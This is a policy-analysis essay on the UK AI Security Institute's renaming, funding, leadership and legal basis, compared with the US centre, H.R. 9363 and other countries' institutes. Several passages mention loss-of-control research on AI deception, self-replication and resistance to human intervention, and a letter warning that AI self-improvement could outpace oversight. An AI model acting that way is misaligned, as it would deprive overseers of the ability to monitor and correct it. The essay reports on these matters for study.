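On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier, at the Paris summit, Vice President Vance had warned governments against excessive regulation of AI, and Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Many observers saw the new name as a gesture to the Trump administration. The timing supports that interpretation, though Kyle described the change as a sharper focus on national security and crime.

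The government said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It announced a new team, shared with the Home Office, to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and producing child abuse images. It also promised closer work with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle added that the institute's work would not change. To test that assurance, the table compares DSIT's plan of November 2023 with the February 2025 announcement and the research areas that UK AISI listed in mid-2026.

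| Subject | November 2023 | Since February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Tests of help with cybercrime and with biological and chemical weapons | Much the same, with closer links to defence and security agencies | Kept |
| Crime | Part of the tests of dangerous uses | A dedicated team with the Home Office | Expanded |
| Bias and discrimination | Tests of biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and tools to find bias in training data | Excluded | Dropped |
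| Freedom of speech | Not among the test priorities | Excluded | Little practical change |
| Influence on people | Tests of manipulation, persuasion, psychological effects and damage to democracy | Research on how AI could sway people's views and reduce their autonomy | Kept under a new heading |
| Safeguards | Tests of how easily people can defeat them | Much the same | Kept |
| Loss of control | Tests of deception, self-replication and resistance to human intervention | Separate research on alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control and autonomy | Expanded |
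| Resilience | Nothing specific | Research on how society can cope as AI spreads through critical sectors | Added, though related grants had begun in 2024 |

Kyle's assurance was mostly right. The institute had studied criminal uses of AI from the beginning. It lost little when ministers ruled out work on threats to free speech, because it had not planned to test for them. Its main loss was the work on bias and discrimination. In 2023, DSIT had named the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, among the organisations whose work the tests would build on. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected when the work on bias was dropped.

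The exclusion limits what the public can learn from the institute. Its later reports contain little about discrimination, but this does not show that the problem has shrunk, because ministers had told staff to concentrate on other things.

Other research that could embarrass developers or politicians continued. In December 2025 *Science* published a study by the institute's staff and outside researchers of how conversational AI persuades people on political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants. This kind of work fell under the tests of harm to democracy in the 2023 plan. Research on loss of control also grew. Five months after the renaming, the institute launched a £15 million international fund for alignment research.

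The institute continued its practical work with companies under the new focus. In September 2025, OpenAI credited the British staff with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and the American centre with finding flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Some of the British reports led to fixes. There is no public sign that the renaming led to job losses in the technical teams or a smaller budget.

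### A new prime minister and a new parent department

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer, also of Labour, as prime minister in July 2026. He appointed the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had dealt with the institute in a more junior post under Starmer, according to Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026).

Two days later Burnham broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) said that other departments would take over DSIT's work and that the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, would take responsibility for the institute. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed the institute more precisely in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

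The institute's parent department did change, although its website still named DSIT at the end of November. SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity* reported that the institute had moved, and the Cabinet Office announced a senior appointment there in September. The business department's name appears on some AI announcements because Narayan is a minister in both departments. The business department also kept part of AI policy, including growth and infrastructure, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026).

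The exact date of the handover is less clear. More than seven weeks after the break-up, the government told a parliamentary committee that it had not yet settled where a few policy areas and corporate functions would go. It expected to finish by the end of September.

The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how British government works, criticised the break-up, arguing that such changes use up time and energy and that DSIT had only just recovered from the previous one. Labour closed DSIT two years after moving the government's digital teams there from the Cabinet Office, a 2024 change that BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* explains.

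The institute was slow to deal with Parliament during these months. In July the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet its staff for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The committee did not get an answer until September, and the date offered fell in a parliamentary recess. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained to the institute's director that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. The reorganisation may explain the delay, but this was a poor start for a body that had just moved closer to the prime minister.

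Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 taskforce, to direct the government's AI strategy. Ollie Ilott leads it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). He was the institute's first director. His departure would count as a loss if we measured only the institute's leadership, but the government kept his experience and put it to use in the office that sets AI policy.

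### New directors and a part-time vice-chair

Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was interim director in June 2026. By early September Henry de Zoete was director, and by the end of November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell. De Zoete had advised Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, on AI in 2023 and helped him create the institute that year. A Labour government later appointed him to run it, which suggests that neither party saw the institute as the other's project.

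The technical leadership changed too. At the end of September Jade Leung gave up two full-time jobs, as the institute's chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI, for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office credited her with helping to build the institute's technical research. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The institute still had her advice, but she no longer managed its technical work day to day or gave it its most direct link to the prime minister. The government said it would appoint a new adviser in due course.

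The institute has kept its scientific leaders better than its directors. Keeping the scientists may matter more for its expertise, because they decide what to test and how, while directors negotiate with ministers. But Leung did both jobs, and her case shows how much of an institute's influence can depend on one person.

### Money, staff and access to models

The available figures show strong growth in technical staff, although they are not yearly. The department had one full-time researcher in frontier AI in June 2023. The institute had more than 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than 100 by mid-2026. It also employs people in policy, strategy and operations, who are not included in these figures.

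The budget is harder to follow. The £100 million of 2023 was an initial sum for a new programme, while the £66 million of mid-2026 is an annual budget, so the difference between them does not show that funding fell. The £66 million pays for grants to outside researchers as well as salaries. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities that cost more than £1.5 billion.

In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). That would fund the American centre for 16 years at its present $10 million a year. The same package included £100 million for a separate laboratory to detect and track biological threats with AI. The announcement came after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during testing, including one in the institute's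 own test in August. The institute evidently did not lose its funding over that mistake, and general alarm about such incidents may even have helped it.

More money did not guarantee the institute access to models. It had more than 100 technical staff by September, when news emerged that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the matter with Burnham in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed risks to national security.

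### The letter of 29 November

On Sunday 29 November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell wrote a four-page letter to Burnham about AI systems that help build their successors. He read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and his office published it that afternoon.

The directors warned that companies were already using AI to develop their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up their work. They did not know how far this would go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement (recursive self-improvement). According to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), they concluded that, if nothing changed, AI might improve faster than people learned to supervise and control it. They added that they remained highly uncertain.

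They wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and that there is no reliable evidence that present safety techniques will work on more capable systems. They also argued that if AI takes over more of the development work, progress could accelerate while people's ability to monitor it declines. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, gives the companies' own figures for this shift. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

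The institute had been preparing for this subject since its first month. Under loss of control, DSIT's 2023 plan included possible tests of whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones, which was then a fairly speculative concern. The institute worked on autonomy and control throughout the next three years, and could then brief the prime minister on the subject. This is the best British example of what supporters of lasting expertise hope for, because staff had begun studying a danger before ministers urgently needed advice about it.

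Burnham called for human control of AI at every level, openness from developers about risks, independent checks on how they manage those risks, and a focus on public benefit. These proposals were his own; the passages he read out contain no requests. He also gave the institute more to do. Under the plans in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami in mid-December, and offer its expertise to other governments and its evaluations to AI companies. Burnham would chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

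The public heard less caution than the institute's directors had expressed. The directors had called the prospect of recursive self-improvement highly uncertain, but Burnham told the committee that it had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributed those words to the institute, although the transcript shows that they were Burnham's own. Technical advisers can influence a decision and still have little control over how politicians and newspapers present their evidence.

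The letter's influence on Burnham is also hard to judge. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for its G20 presidency in 2027, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors wrote. He told the committee that his intervention drew on conversations with AI companies and other leaders as well as the institute's work. The letter probably gave him evidence and authority for a policy he was already preparing.

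The warning's publication is only modest evidence of the institute's independence, because the warning was useful to the prime minister, who had asked for it to be public, even though it was uncomfortable for AI companies. The institute's disclosure in August that its own test had affected real organisations is better evidence, since staff had to admit their own mistake.

### Two institutes, three years on

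The table uses the same nine measures as the one for the American institute.

| Measure | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | Unchanged |
| Legal basis | Decision by ministers | Unchanged | Unchanged, but under the Cabinet Office instead of DSIT |
| Budget | Promise to continue the taskforce's yearly funding | No separate year-end figure | £66 million a year, with another £120 million promised |
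| Headcount | More than 30 technical staff in May | No separate year-end figure | More than 100 technical staff in mid-2026 |
| Leadership | Ollie Ilott, the first director | Adam Beaumont, as interim director | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, with Jade Leung as part-time vice-chair |
| Mission | Safety and security, including harms to society | More on crime and national security, nothing on bias | Much the same, plus international standards |
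| Access to models | Voluntary, with joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary access continued | Voluntary, with Mythos 5.1 withheld |
| Freedom to publish | Joint reports on leading American models | Continued, including a study of political persuasion | Continued, including reports on leading American models |
| Influence on decisions | Test results shared with developers | OpenAI fixed some weaknesses that the staff had found | The prime minister quoted the directors' warning in Parliament |

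The British and American institutes are more alike than their reputations suggest. Their governments removed "safety" from both names within four months of each other in 2025, and ended both institutes' work on bias. In 2026 both institutes moved closer to the head of government. The British one did so openly and as a whole, while the American one did so through informal reporting lines and a plan to move three senior officials. Neither has its own statute, and both depend on developers' goodwill.

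The British institute and the American centre differ most in funding, public reporting and leadership. The American centre was given more work on a flat budget, had to stop reporting on leading American models and ended the period with an acting head. The British institute was also given more work, but its staff grew and it kept publishing. It lost one subject from its founding mission, while the American centre lost most of its work on individual rights and much of its cooperation with allies.

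This comparison favours the British institute in one respect, because the institute has yet to serve a government that doubts its purpose. The governing party has changed only once since it was founded, and the incoming party wanted more regulation of AI than the outgoing one. President Trump, by contrast, had campaigned on revoking the executive order behind much of the American institute's work. The next British general election is due by August 2029.

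## Does a basis in law protect technical capacity?

The commerce secretary could close the American centre, and the prime minister could close the British institute, without the legislature's approval. A law establishing these bodies would remove that power. It could also protect the staff's access to models and their freedom to publish, but only if legislators included those protections.

### Why politicians try to bind their successors

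The political scientist Terry Moe gave the usual explanation in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). A party that wins power knows it will eventually lose it, and the next government could use any flexibility in a new agency's design to reverse the agency's purpose. The party therefore writes detailed goals and procedures into law and keeps the agency at a distance from the president. It accepts having less control over the agency because its successors will have less control too.

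An agency's opponents also shape its design, because an American bill seldom passes without some of their votes. They ask for provisions that keep the agency small or easy to challenge. Moe concluded that many American agencies work badly because nobody with influence over their design was mainly trying to make them work well. Presidents want agencies that answer to them, and they can often create one without Congress.

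*Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), by William Howell and David Lewis, covers 425 agencies established between 1946 and 1995. Presidents and their appointees created more than half of them without a specific law, and those agencies had significantly less protection from presidential control than the ones Congress created. These protections include a location outside the cabinet departments, a board at the top, fixed terms for leaders and required qualifications for the job. In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), Lewis found that agencies with more of these protections lasted longer.

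Lewis's earlier work allows a rough estimate of how much legal protection could help. Suppose an agency's risk of ending is 3% a year under a friendly president and 5% under an unfriendly one, in line with the 67% increase in risk he found after a change of party. The agency then has a 67% chance of lasting through eight years of unfriendly presidents. A law that cancelled all the extra risk would raise that chance to 79%.

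The true effect may well be smaller, because Congress tends to protect agencies that already have wide support, and that support would help them survive anyway.

Lewis's data also end in 1997, and some of these protections have since weakened. Congress made the US Agency for International Development an independent agency by law in 1998, but the Trump administration dismantled it within six months in 2025. That May, the Supreme Court let the president keep two members of independent boards out of their posts while their lawsuits continued, although the law allowed removal only for cause. Congress can also stop funding a body without repealing the law that created it, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

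### What H.R. 9363 would do

U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would put the American centre into law. Jay Obernolte introduced the bill, H.R. 9363, on 18 June 2026 with one Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors. A week later the House Science Committee replaced the bill's text with its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which contains the following provisions.

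The bill would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. This would be the centre's fourth name, though the bill's entry for the table of contents still reads "Center for AI Standards and Innovation". The secretary would be allowed, but not required, to study whether to move the centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it an agency in its own right.

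The secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint a director within three months, who must have suitable experience. The bill sets no fixed term, requires no Senate vote and doesn't limit the grounds for dismissal. Of the protections that Lewis studied, it offers only a loose requirement for qualifications.

The director's duties are similar to the centre's present tasks. Staff would examine how well AI systems resist seven named threats, including tampering, jailbreaks and data theft. They would evaluate American models under voluntary agreements, evaluate models from rival states, and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards. The agreements could cover classified evaluations, whereas the centre's mission since June 2025 has mentioned only unclassified ones.

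The bill leaves its most important definition to the centre. Within 180 days, NIST would publish a definition of the AI systems covered, based on their characteristics and capabilities, and the director could update it whenever necessary. This could help avoid the problem with the computing threshold in Biden's order, but someone at the centre would have to notice when the definition was out of date.

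The secretary could set aside the normal federal rules on hiring and pay for a small group of specialists. Their basic pay could reach the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. The secretary could appoint no more than 15 people "under this subsection". This wording is careless, because the same subsection contains the power to hire everyone else at the centre, so a strict reader could apply the limit to the whole staff. The sponsors evidently meant to limit only the specialists, since Roll Call describes the limit as a cap on "critical technical experts" and the proposed budget would pay for far more than 15 people.

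Under the bill, the director "may" release any evaluation, so neither Congress nor the public could insist on seeing one. Whatever a developer shares with the centre would also be exempt from freedom of information requests. The centre could not publish it without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities.

The ban on regulatory use should make developers more willing to share, but it could also keep regulators from acting on serious risks. If a company gave the centre its own test results showing that a model can help design a dangerous virus, a state regulator could not act on them unless it obtained the same facts in some other way. The bill also leaves unclear whether the centre's own findings count as information that the developer "provided". If they do, developers could block reports like those the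 British and American institutes published jointly in 2024.

The director would have no power to make or enforce rules. The centre could share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Two other provisions would give the centre more standing in Washington. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The commerce secretary would also have to report every year to one committee in each chamber on the centre's budget, its goals and any shortage of skilled staff, which would make a loss of engineers harder to hide from Congress.

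The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits spending up to a certain sum, but Congress provides the money through a separate act, an appropriation, and can appropriate less than it authorised or nothing at all. The full $20 million would double the centre's present budget and pay for about 57 people at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 each. It is less than a quarter of the $84 million the think tank said the centre needed.

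Finally, the bill has a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The section on the centre would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law in early 2027, the section would expire in early 2032, partway through the last year for which the bill authorises money.

In the toy model, a team with no basis in law had a hazard rate of 0.10 and was worth 40. Suppose a law with a five-year sunset clause halves the hazard rate to 0.05 while it is in force. The team's first five years are then worth about 23.6. The later years add 36.4 if Congress renews the law permanently, but nothing if Congress lets it lapse and the team closes. On these assumptions, the law makes the team worth more than 40 only if the chance of renewal is above 45%.

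The centre would not have to close if the law lapsed, because it has existed since 2023 on the Commerce Department's general powers and could return to them. In the toy model, a team that went back to a hazard rate of 0.10 after five years would be worth about 47.9, so even a temporary law would have helped. But an unfriendly administration might treat the expiry date as a reason to close the centre.

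### A unanimous vote and no law

The original text of the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) required the director to publish the voluntary standards and guidelines that the centre helped to write. The revised text dropped that duty and added that the centre's publications should go through NIST's internal review where the director finds this practicable. These revisions go further than the "conforming and technical changes" described in the committee's official summary of the June meeting. The internal review could protect the quality of the reports, or it could give officials another way to delay them.

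The revised text also instructs the director to seek advice from universities and nonprofit groups, which the centre's 2025 mission had largely left out. It requires the centre to coordinate its definition of covered systems with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which makes the definition better informed but slower to change.

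The House Science Committee says it approved the bill on 25 June by 29 votes to none. Members first added three tasks by voice vote: standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their outputs, and tracking of AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. The directors of the British institute wrote to their prime minister about the third five months later.

Obernolte proposed raising the authorisation to $100 million a year and removing the cap on experts, then withdrew both amendments. Roll Call reported that he called $20 million "insufficient" but admitted that nobody yet knew the right amount. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also supported a higher figure but did not want funding to endanger the bill. This is close to what Moe described, since the sponsors accepted a weaker agency than they wanted in order to hold their coalition together.

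Committee support was not enough to get an earlier bill through Congress. In September 2024 the same committee passed a bill to establish a centre. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The bill would have authorised $10 million and extended NIST's special hiring powers from 2027 to 2029, according to a cost estimate by Congress's budget office, CBO's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). The office delivered the estimate on 18 December. That Congress ended about two weeks later without passing the bill or a similar one in the Senate.

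H.R. 9363 could easily fail in the same way. House committees cleared 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Congress was then about to leave until mid-November (Shutt, 2026, *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI*). It would have about seven weeks when it returned before 3 January 2027, when any bill that has not become law lapses and its supporters have to start again.

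Democrats won both houses in November's elections and take control in January. The idea could survive this change, because Democrats on the committee voted for the bill and one co-sponsored it. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, ABC News reports. The new majority may want a stronger centre than the one in H.R. 9363. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She would normally be next in line to lead that committee. President Trump would still have to sign any bill.

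The centre's place in law might also depend on a much larger argument over state AI laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would put existing federal AI programmes, including the centre, into law and override state AI laws for three years. The centre could gain a basis in law as a minor part of that deal, or be left without one because Congress cannot agree about the states.

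Another bill, H.R. 8516, would require NIST to set up the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on Bill Sponsor. H.R. 8516 states this condition explicitly, but it also applies to H.R. 9363 in practice.

### What the bill would have prevented

The table applies the revised text of H.R. 9363 to the main changes at the American institute since January 2025, as if the bill had been law throughout.

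| Change in 2025 or 2026 | Would the bill have prevented it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Two new names | Yes, as far as the legal name goes | Only Congress could amend the name |
| Threatened dismissal of staff on probation | No | The bill gives staff no extra protection |
| End of work on discrimination and privacy | No | These subjects are not among the duties |
| Less cooperation with allies | No | The bill allows cooperation but doesn't require it |
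| Rapid turnover of directors | No | Directors have no fixed term, and the deadline to appoint one covers only the first |
| Classified cyber tests given to other agencies | Probably not | The centre could run such tests, but so could others |
| Halt on reports about leading American models | No | Publication is optional |
| Informal reporting to the White House | No | Only moving the whole centre out of NIST would need a new law |
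| Flat budget of $10 million | Not by itself | Congress would still have to appropriate more |

Even the name would have had only partial protection. In September 2025 President Trump authorised "Department of War" as a secondary title for the Department of Defense, whose legal name only Congress can change. He could also have used "Super Intelligence" in a secondary title.

The bill might have made the halt on publishing slightly harder to impose, because it gives the decision to the director. White House officials would have had to persuade the director or replace them. But the centre had three heads in four months in 2026, so replacing the director does not seem to have been very hard.

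H.R. 9363 would mainly protect the centre from outright closure, which has not happened. That protection still has some value, because the centre seemed to come close to losing most of its staff in February 2025. A legal requirement to publish an unclassified summary of each evaluation within, say, 90 days would have achieved much more, because it would have made the June 2026 halt illegal.

### The EU's testers and the rule they serve

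The European Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, before the AI Act became law. The Act then defined the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so the Commission can reorganize its departments but must keep doing the office's work unless the EU changes the law.

The European Commission has powers that the American and British institutes lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. It can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. A company that refuses the Commission access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British institute had no comparable power when Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to it.

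The EU's AI Act has not ensured that the AI Office has enough people to carry out its legal duties. The office has struggled to hire specialists, and in 2026 it had about as many staff as the Commission had promised two years earlier. The Act gives the Commission deadlines and powers but doesn't require it to employ a minimum number of engineers.

Still, the rule probably helped the office grow, because a department that must enforce a law by a set date has a stronger claim on the budget than one that only does useful research. About 40 more posts are due in 2027, soon after the new powers took effect.

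A team that serves a rule may lose its purpose if legislators weaken the rule. In the toy model, a team that closes when its rule ends faces the rule's hazard as well as its own, so it is worth 6/(0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30), or about 13.3, instead of 40. EU law is much harder to repeal than an American executive order, because the Commission has to propose the change and the Parliament and the member governments have to agree. If the rule's hazard rate were 0.05 instead of 0.30, the team would be worth 30. That is still less than 40, but a team with legal powers should also do more good each year.

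An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The EU's AI Office kept expanding. This is only weak evidence that an office can keep its capacity when the law behind it is weakened, because national authorities were to enforce most of the postponed duties, and the AI Office's own powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. A fair test would be possible only if the EU weakened the duties on those models.

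If that happened, the engineers would still know how to test a model but would lose the right to demand access to one. The Commission might also move their posts to another law that had become more urgent. The AI Act provides for a review, by August 2028, of whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024 inside a public research institute for electronics and telecommunications. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 12, the science minister "may" operate an AI safety institute. The article lists the institute's tasks, which include analyzing risks and researching how to evaluate AI systems, and lets the government contribute to its costs.

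The word "may" makes this protection weak. A future minister could close the institute without breaking the law, though the Assembly's recognition of it would make that more awkward. The Act also helps by creating a need for the staff's skills. It requires developers of the most computationally demanding systems to assess and reduce risks, so the ministry needs people who can judge whether they have done so. The institute survived a change of president from one party to another in June 2025, but the Act had not yet taken effect, so it explains little of that survival.

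In May 2025, Japan passed a law to promote AI. The law set up a cabinet-level headquarters and called for a national plan, but it contains no fines and does not establish Japan's AI Safety Institute, which remains part of an existing public agency. The government nevertheless plans to expand the institute substantially. Japan's case suggests that a determined government can build technical capacity without a specific law, though a law becomes useful when a later government no longer cares about that capacity.

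### The British debate

Britain came close to giving its institute a legal basis. After winning the 2024 election, Labour promised in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run from day to day. Kyle hoped to legislate within a year, but no such bill had appeared by December 2026.

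Parliament returned to the subject in September 2026. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. On 4 September, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan, the AI minister, about AI safety (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Chair to Minister for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Alex Sobel MP was due to present a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI on 8 September.

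*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to support Sobel's bill, saying a ban wasn't the "right approach", but was exploring narrower measures on national security. At the end of November, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Ministers have therefore not ruled out a law but have given no date for one, and a law on national security might not mention the institute.

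There is a reasonable case for leaving the institute outside statute. Ministers went from announcing a taskforce to launching an institute in seven months, whereas a bill alone could have taken a year. They have since added teams on crime and resilience without going back to Parliament. If legislators had fixed the institute's tasks in 2023, they might have chosen the wrong ones.

Developers may also be more open with testers who can't punish them. OpenAI might have given the British staff less access, or sent lawyers to every meeting, if it had expected each of their reports on its safeguards to lead to an investigation.

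Both arguments are weaker than they look. If ministers can create a body in seven months, they can close it even faster. Goodwill also did not get the institute access to Mythos 5.1. And a body can have a basis in law without becoming a regulator. H.R. 9363, for example, includes a ban on rule-making.

The history of an earlier British body, the Audit Commission, suggests that a statute can delay an organisation's closure without keeping most of its experts. The commission checked the accounts of local councils in England, and a new government announced its abolition in August 2010. Because the commission existed by law, ministers needed an act of Parliament to abolish it, and it did not close until March 2015. But the government had moved most of the commission's auditors to private firms by the end of 2012.

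The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's economic forecasts, has better protection. The Treasury set it up in May 2010, and Parliament put it into law the next year. The law requires the office to publish forecasts and gives it a right to the government information it needs, but it cannot block a budget. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without asking for a forecast, and the price of government debt fell sharply. Labour passed a law in 2024 requiring the office to publish its own assessment if ministers try this again.

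Parliament could copy much of this for the AI Security Institute. A duty to publish and a fixed term for the director would restrict only ministers, so developers would have little reason to trust the staff less. A right to test models before release would bind private companies, so it would pose the greatest risk to developers' goodwill. But it is also the only one of these protections that would have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1.

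## Can governments keep the people who hold the expertise?

A statute can keep an office open after its specialists have left, as it did at England's Audit Commission. Whether specialists stay depends on their pay, job security and whether anyone acts on their work, all of which ministers can change without repealing a law.

### Why an official would bother to become an expert

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) presents a mathematical model of an official deciding whether to become an expert. The model covers expertise that is worth most inside government, such as knowledge of an agency's records or the details of how it makes policy. Learning it takes effort, and an official who leaves loses most of the benefit.

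The model has a legislature, an official and two periods. Officials are either "zealots", who care about the results of policy, or "slackers", who care only about their pay. Officials know which type they are, but the legislature doesn't. Events run in this order:

1. The legislature decides how much freedom the official will have in setting policy.
2. The official decides whether to make the effort to become an expert.
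3. Circumstances change unpredictably, and only an expert can see how. The official then sets policy within the legislature's limits.
4. The official chooses whether to stay or take an outside job that pays more. An official who wants to stay may still lose the post.
5. The legislature, which can see whether the official became an expert, decides how much freedom to allow in the next period. A newcomer fills any vacancy.

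Slackers never learn, because learning brings them no money, and they leave as soon as they can. Zealots learn only if

(1 − pζ) × a + p × (b − g) > c.

Here c is the effort of learning, p is the chance that an official who wants to stay can do so, ζ is the share of zealots among recruits, and g is how much more the outside job pays. The other two terms measure the value the zealot places on better policy. The term a is the first-period gain from making decisions as an expert, and b is the second-period gain over what an untrained official with a newcomer's freedom would achieve.

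Suppose, with invented numbers, that a = 8, b = 10, g = 2 and c = 11, and that a quarter of recruits are zealots. The left side is 8 + 6p, so a zealot learns only if p, the chance of keeping the job, is above one half. If the pay gap g were 4, p would have to be above three quarters. At a gap of 6, even a guaranteed job would not be enough.

An official who was already an expert would still choose to stay with a gap of that size, having already put in the effort to learn. A team could therefore keep its experienced staff for years while its newcomers stopped learning the job, and a staff list would not show that they had stopped.

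Job security also isn't enough to make officials learn if their work has too little influence. If ministers cared less about the official's work, so that a and b were half as large, the left side could never exceed 6, and no zealot would learn even with a job for life.

Gailmard and Patty conclude that the only experts a government can have are committed ones, not the neutral ones that civil service reformers hoped for. Engineers who give up most of their pay to test models at a government AI institute often have strong views about AI, and a new government may distrust them because of those views. In Gailmard and Patty's model, a legislature whose aims are far from an official's gives the official no discretion, and the official then doesn't develop expertise.

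The model fits only part of an AI tester's job. It leaves out skills that other employers pay for, because the labour market already rewards people for learning them. An engineer who can build a simulated network for testing hacking skills has many possible employers, so the government's main difficulty is keeping that engineer. The model applies better to what testers learn only in government, such as which secrets an intelligence agency can share or how to explain an uncertain result to a minister.

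### What happens to staff after an election

Surveys of senior American officials support the main predictions. In *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service*, Bertelli and Lewis (2013) used a 2007–2008 survey of federal executives and found that those with good outside options were more likely to want to leave, unless their skills were highly specific to their agency. Executives with little influence over policy were also more likely to want to leave.

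Richardson (2019), in *Politicization and Expertise*, found that executives who saw their agency as politicised were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build expertise. Executives who disagreed with the political appointees were also more likely to see their agency as politicised, so it is hard to tell whether politicisation drove people away or whether they were unhappy with the new policies.

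In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) used personnel records to follow 3.5 million civilian employees outside the defence departments from 1988 to 2011. They compared departures in a president's first year with those in other years, after accounting for factors such as age, occupation and local unemployment. Among about 7,000 career senior executives, 7.7% left in an ordinary year and 9.3% in a president's first year, a difference of about 110 people.

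More senior executives left when their agency's political reputation clashed with the president's views and the president rarely talked about its subject. Over three years that included a change of president, about 26% left such agencies, compared with about 20% in favoured agencies when the presidency did not change. The paper's most striking figure, a 31% increase, comes from this difference of about six departures per hundred executives.

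Elections made little difference to departures below the top level. Staff in the three highest ordinary grades, which include many senior engineers and scientists, were slightly less likely to leave in a president's first year. Bolton and colleagues suggest that they stayed to compete for the jobs opening up above them.

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, found no political cycle in civil service departures between 1997 and 2019. But officials who stayed under a president of the other party performed worse, which a count of departures would not show. Contracts they managed had cost overruns about 8% larger, which the study attributes to lower morale.

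In Brazil, where politicians have more control over jobs, pupils in town-run schools scored 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower after a change of the party in power. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. Which party wins a very close race is almost a matter of chance, so the towns should otherwise be similar.

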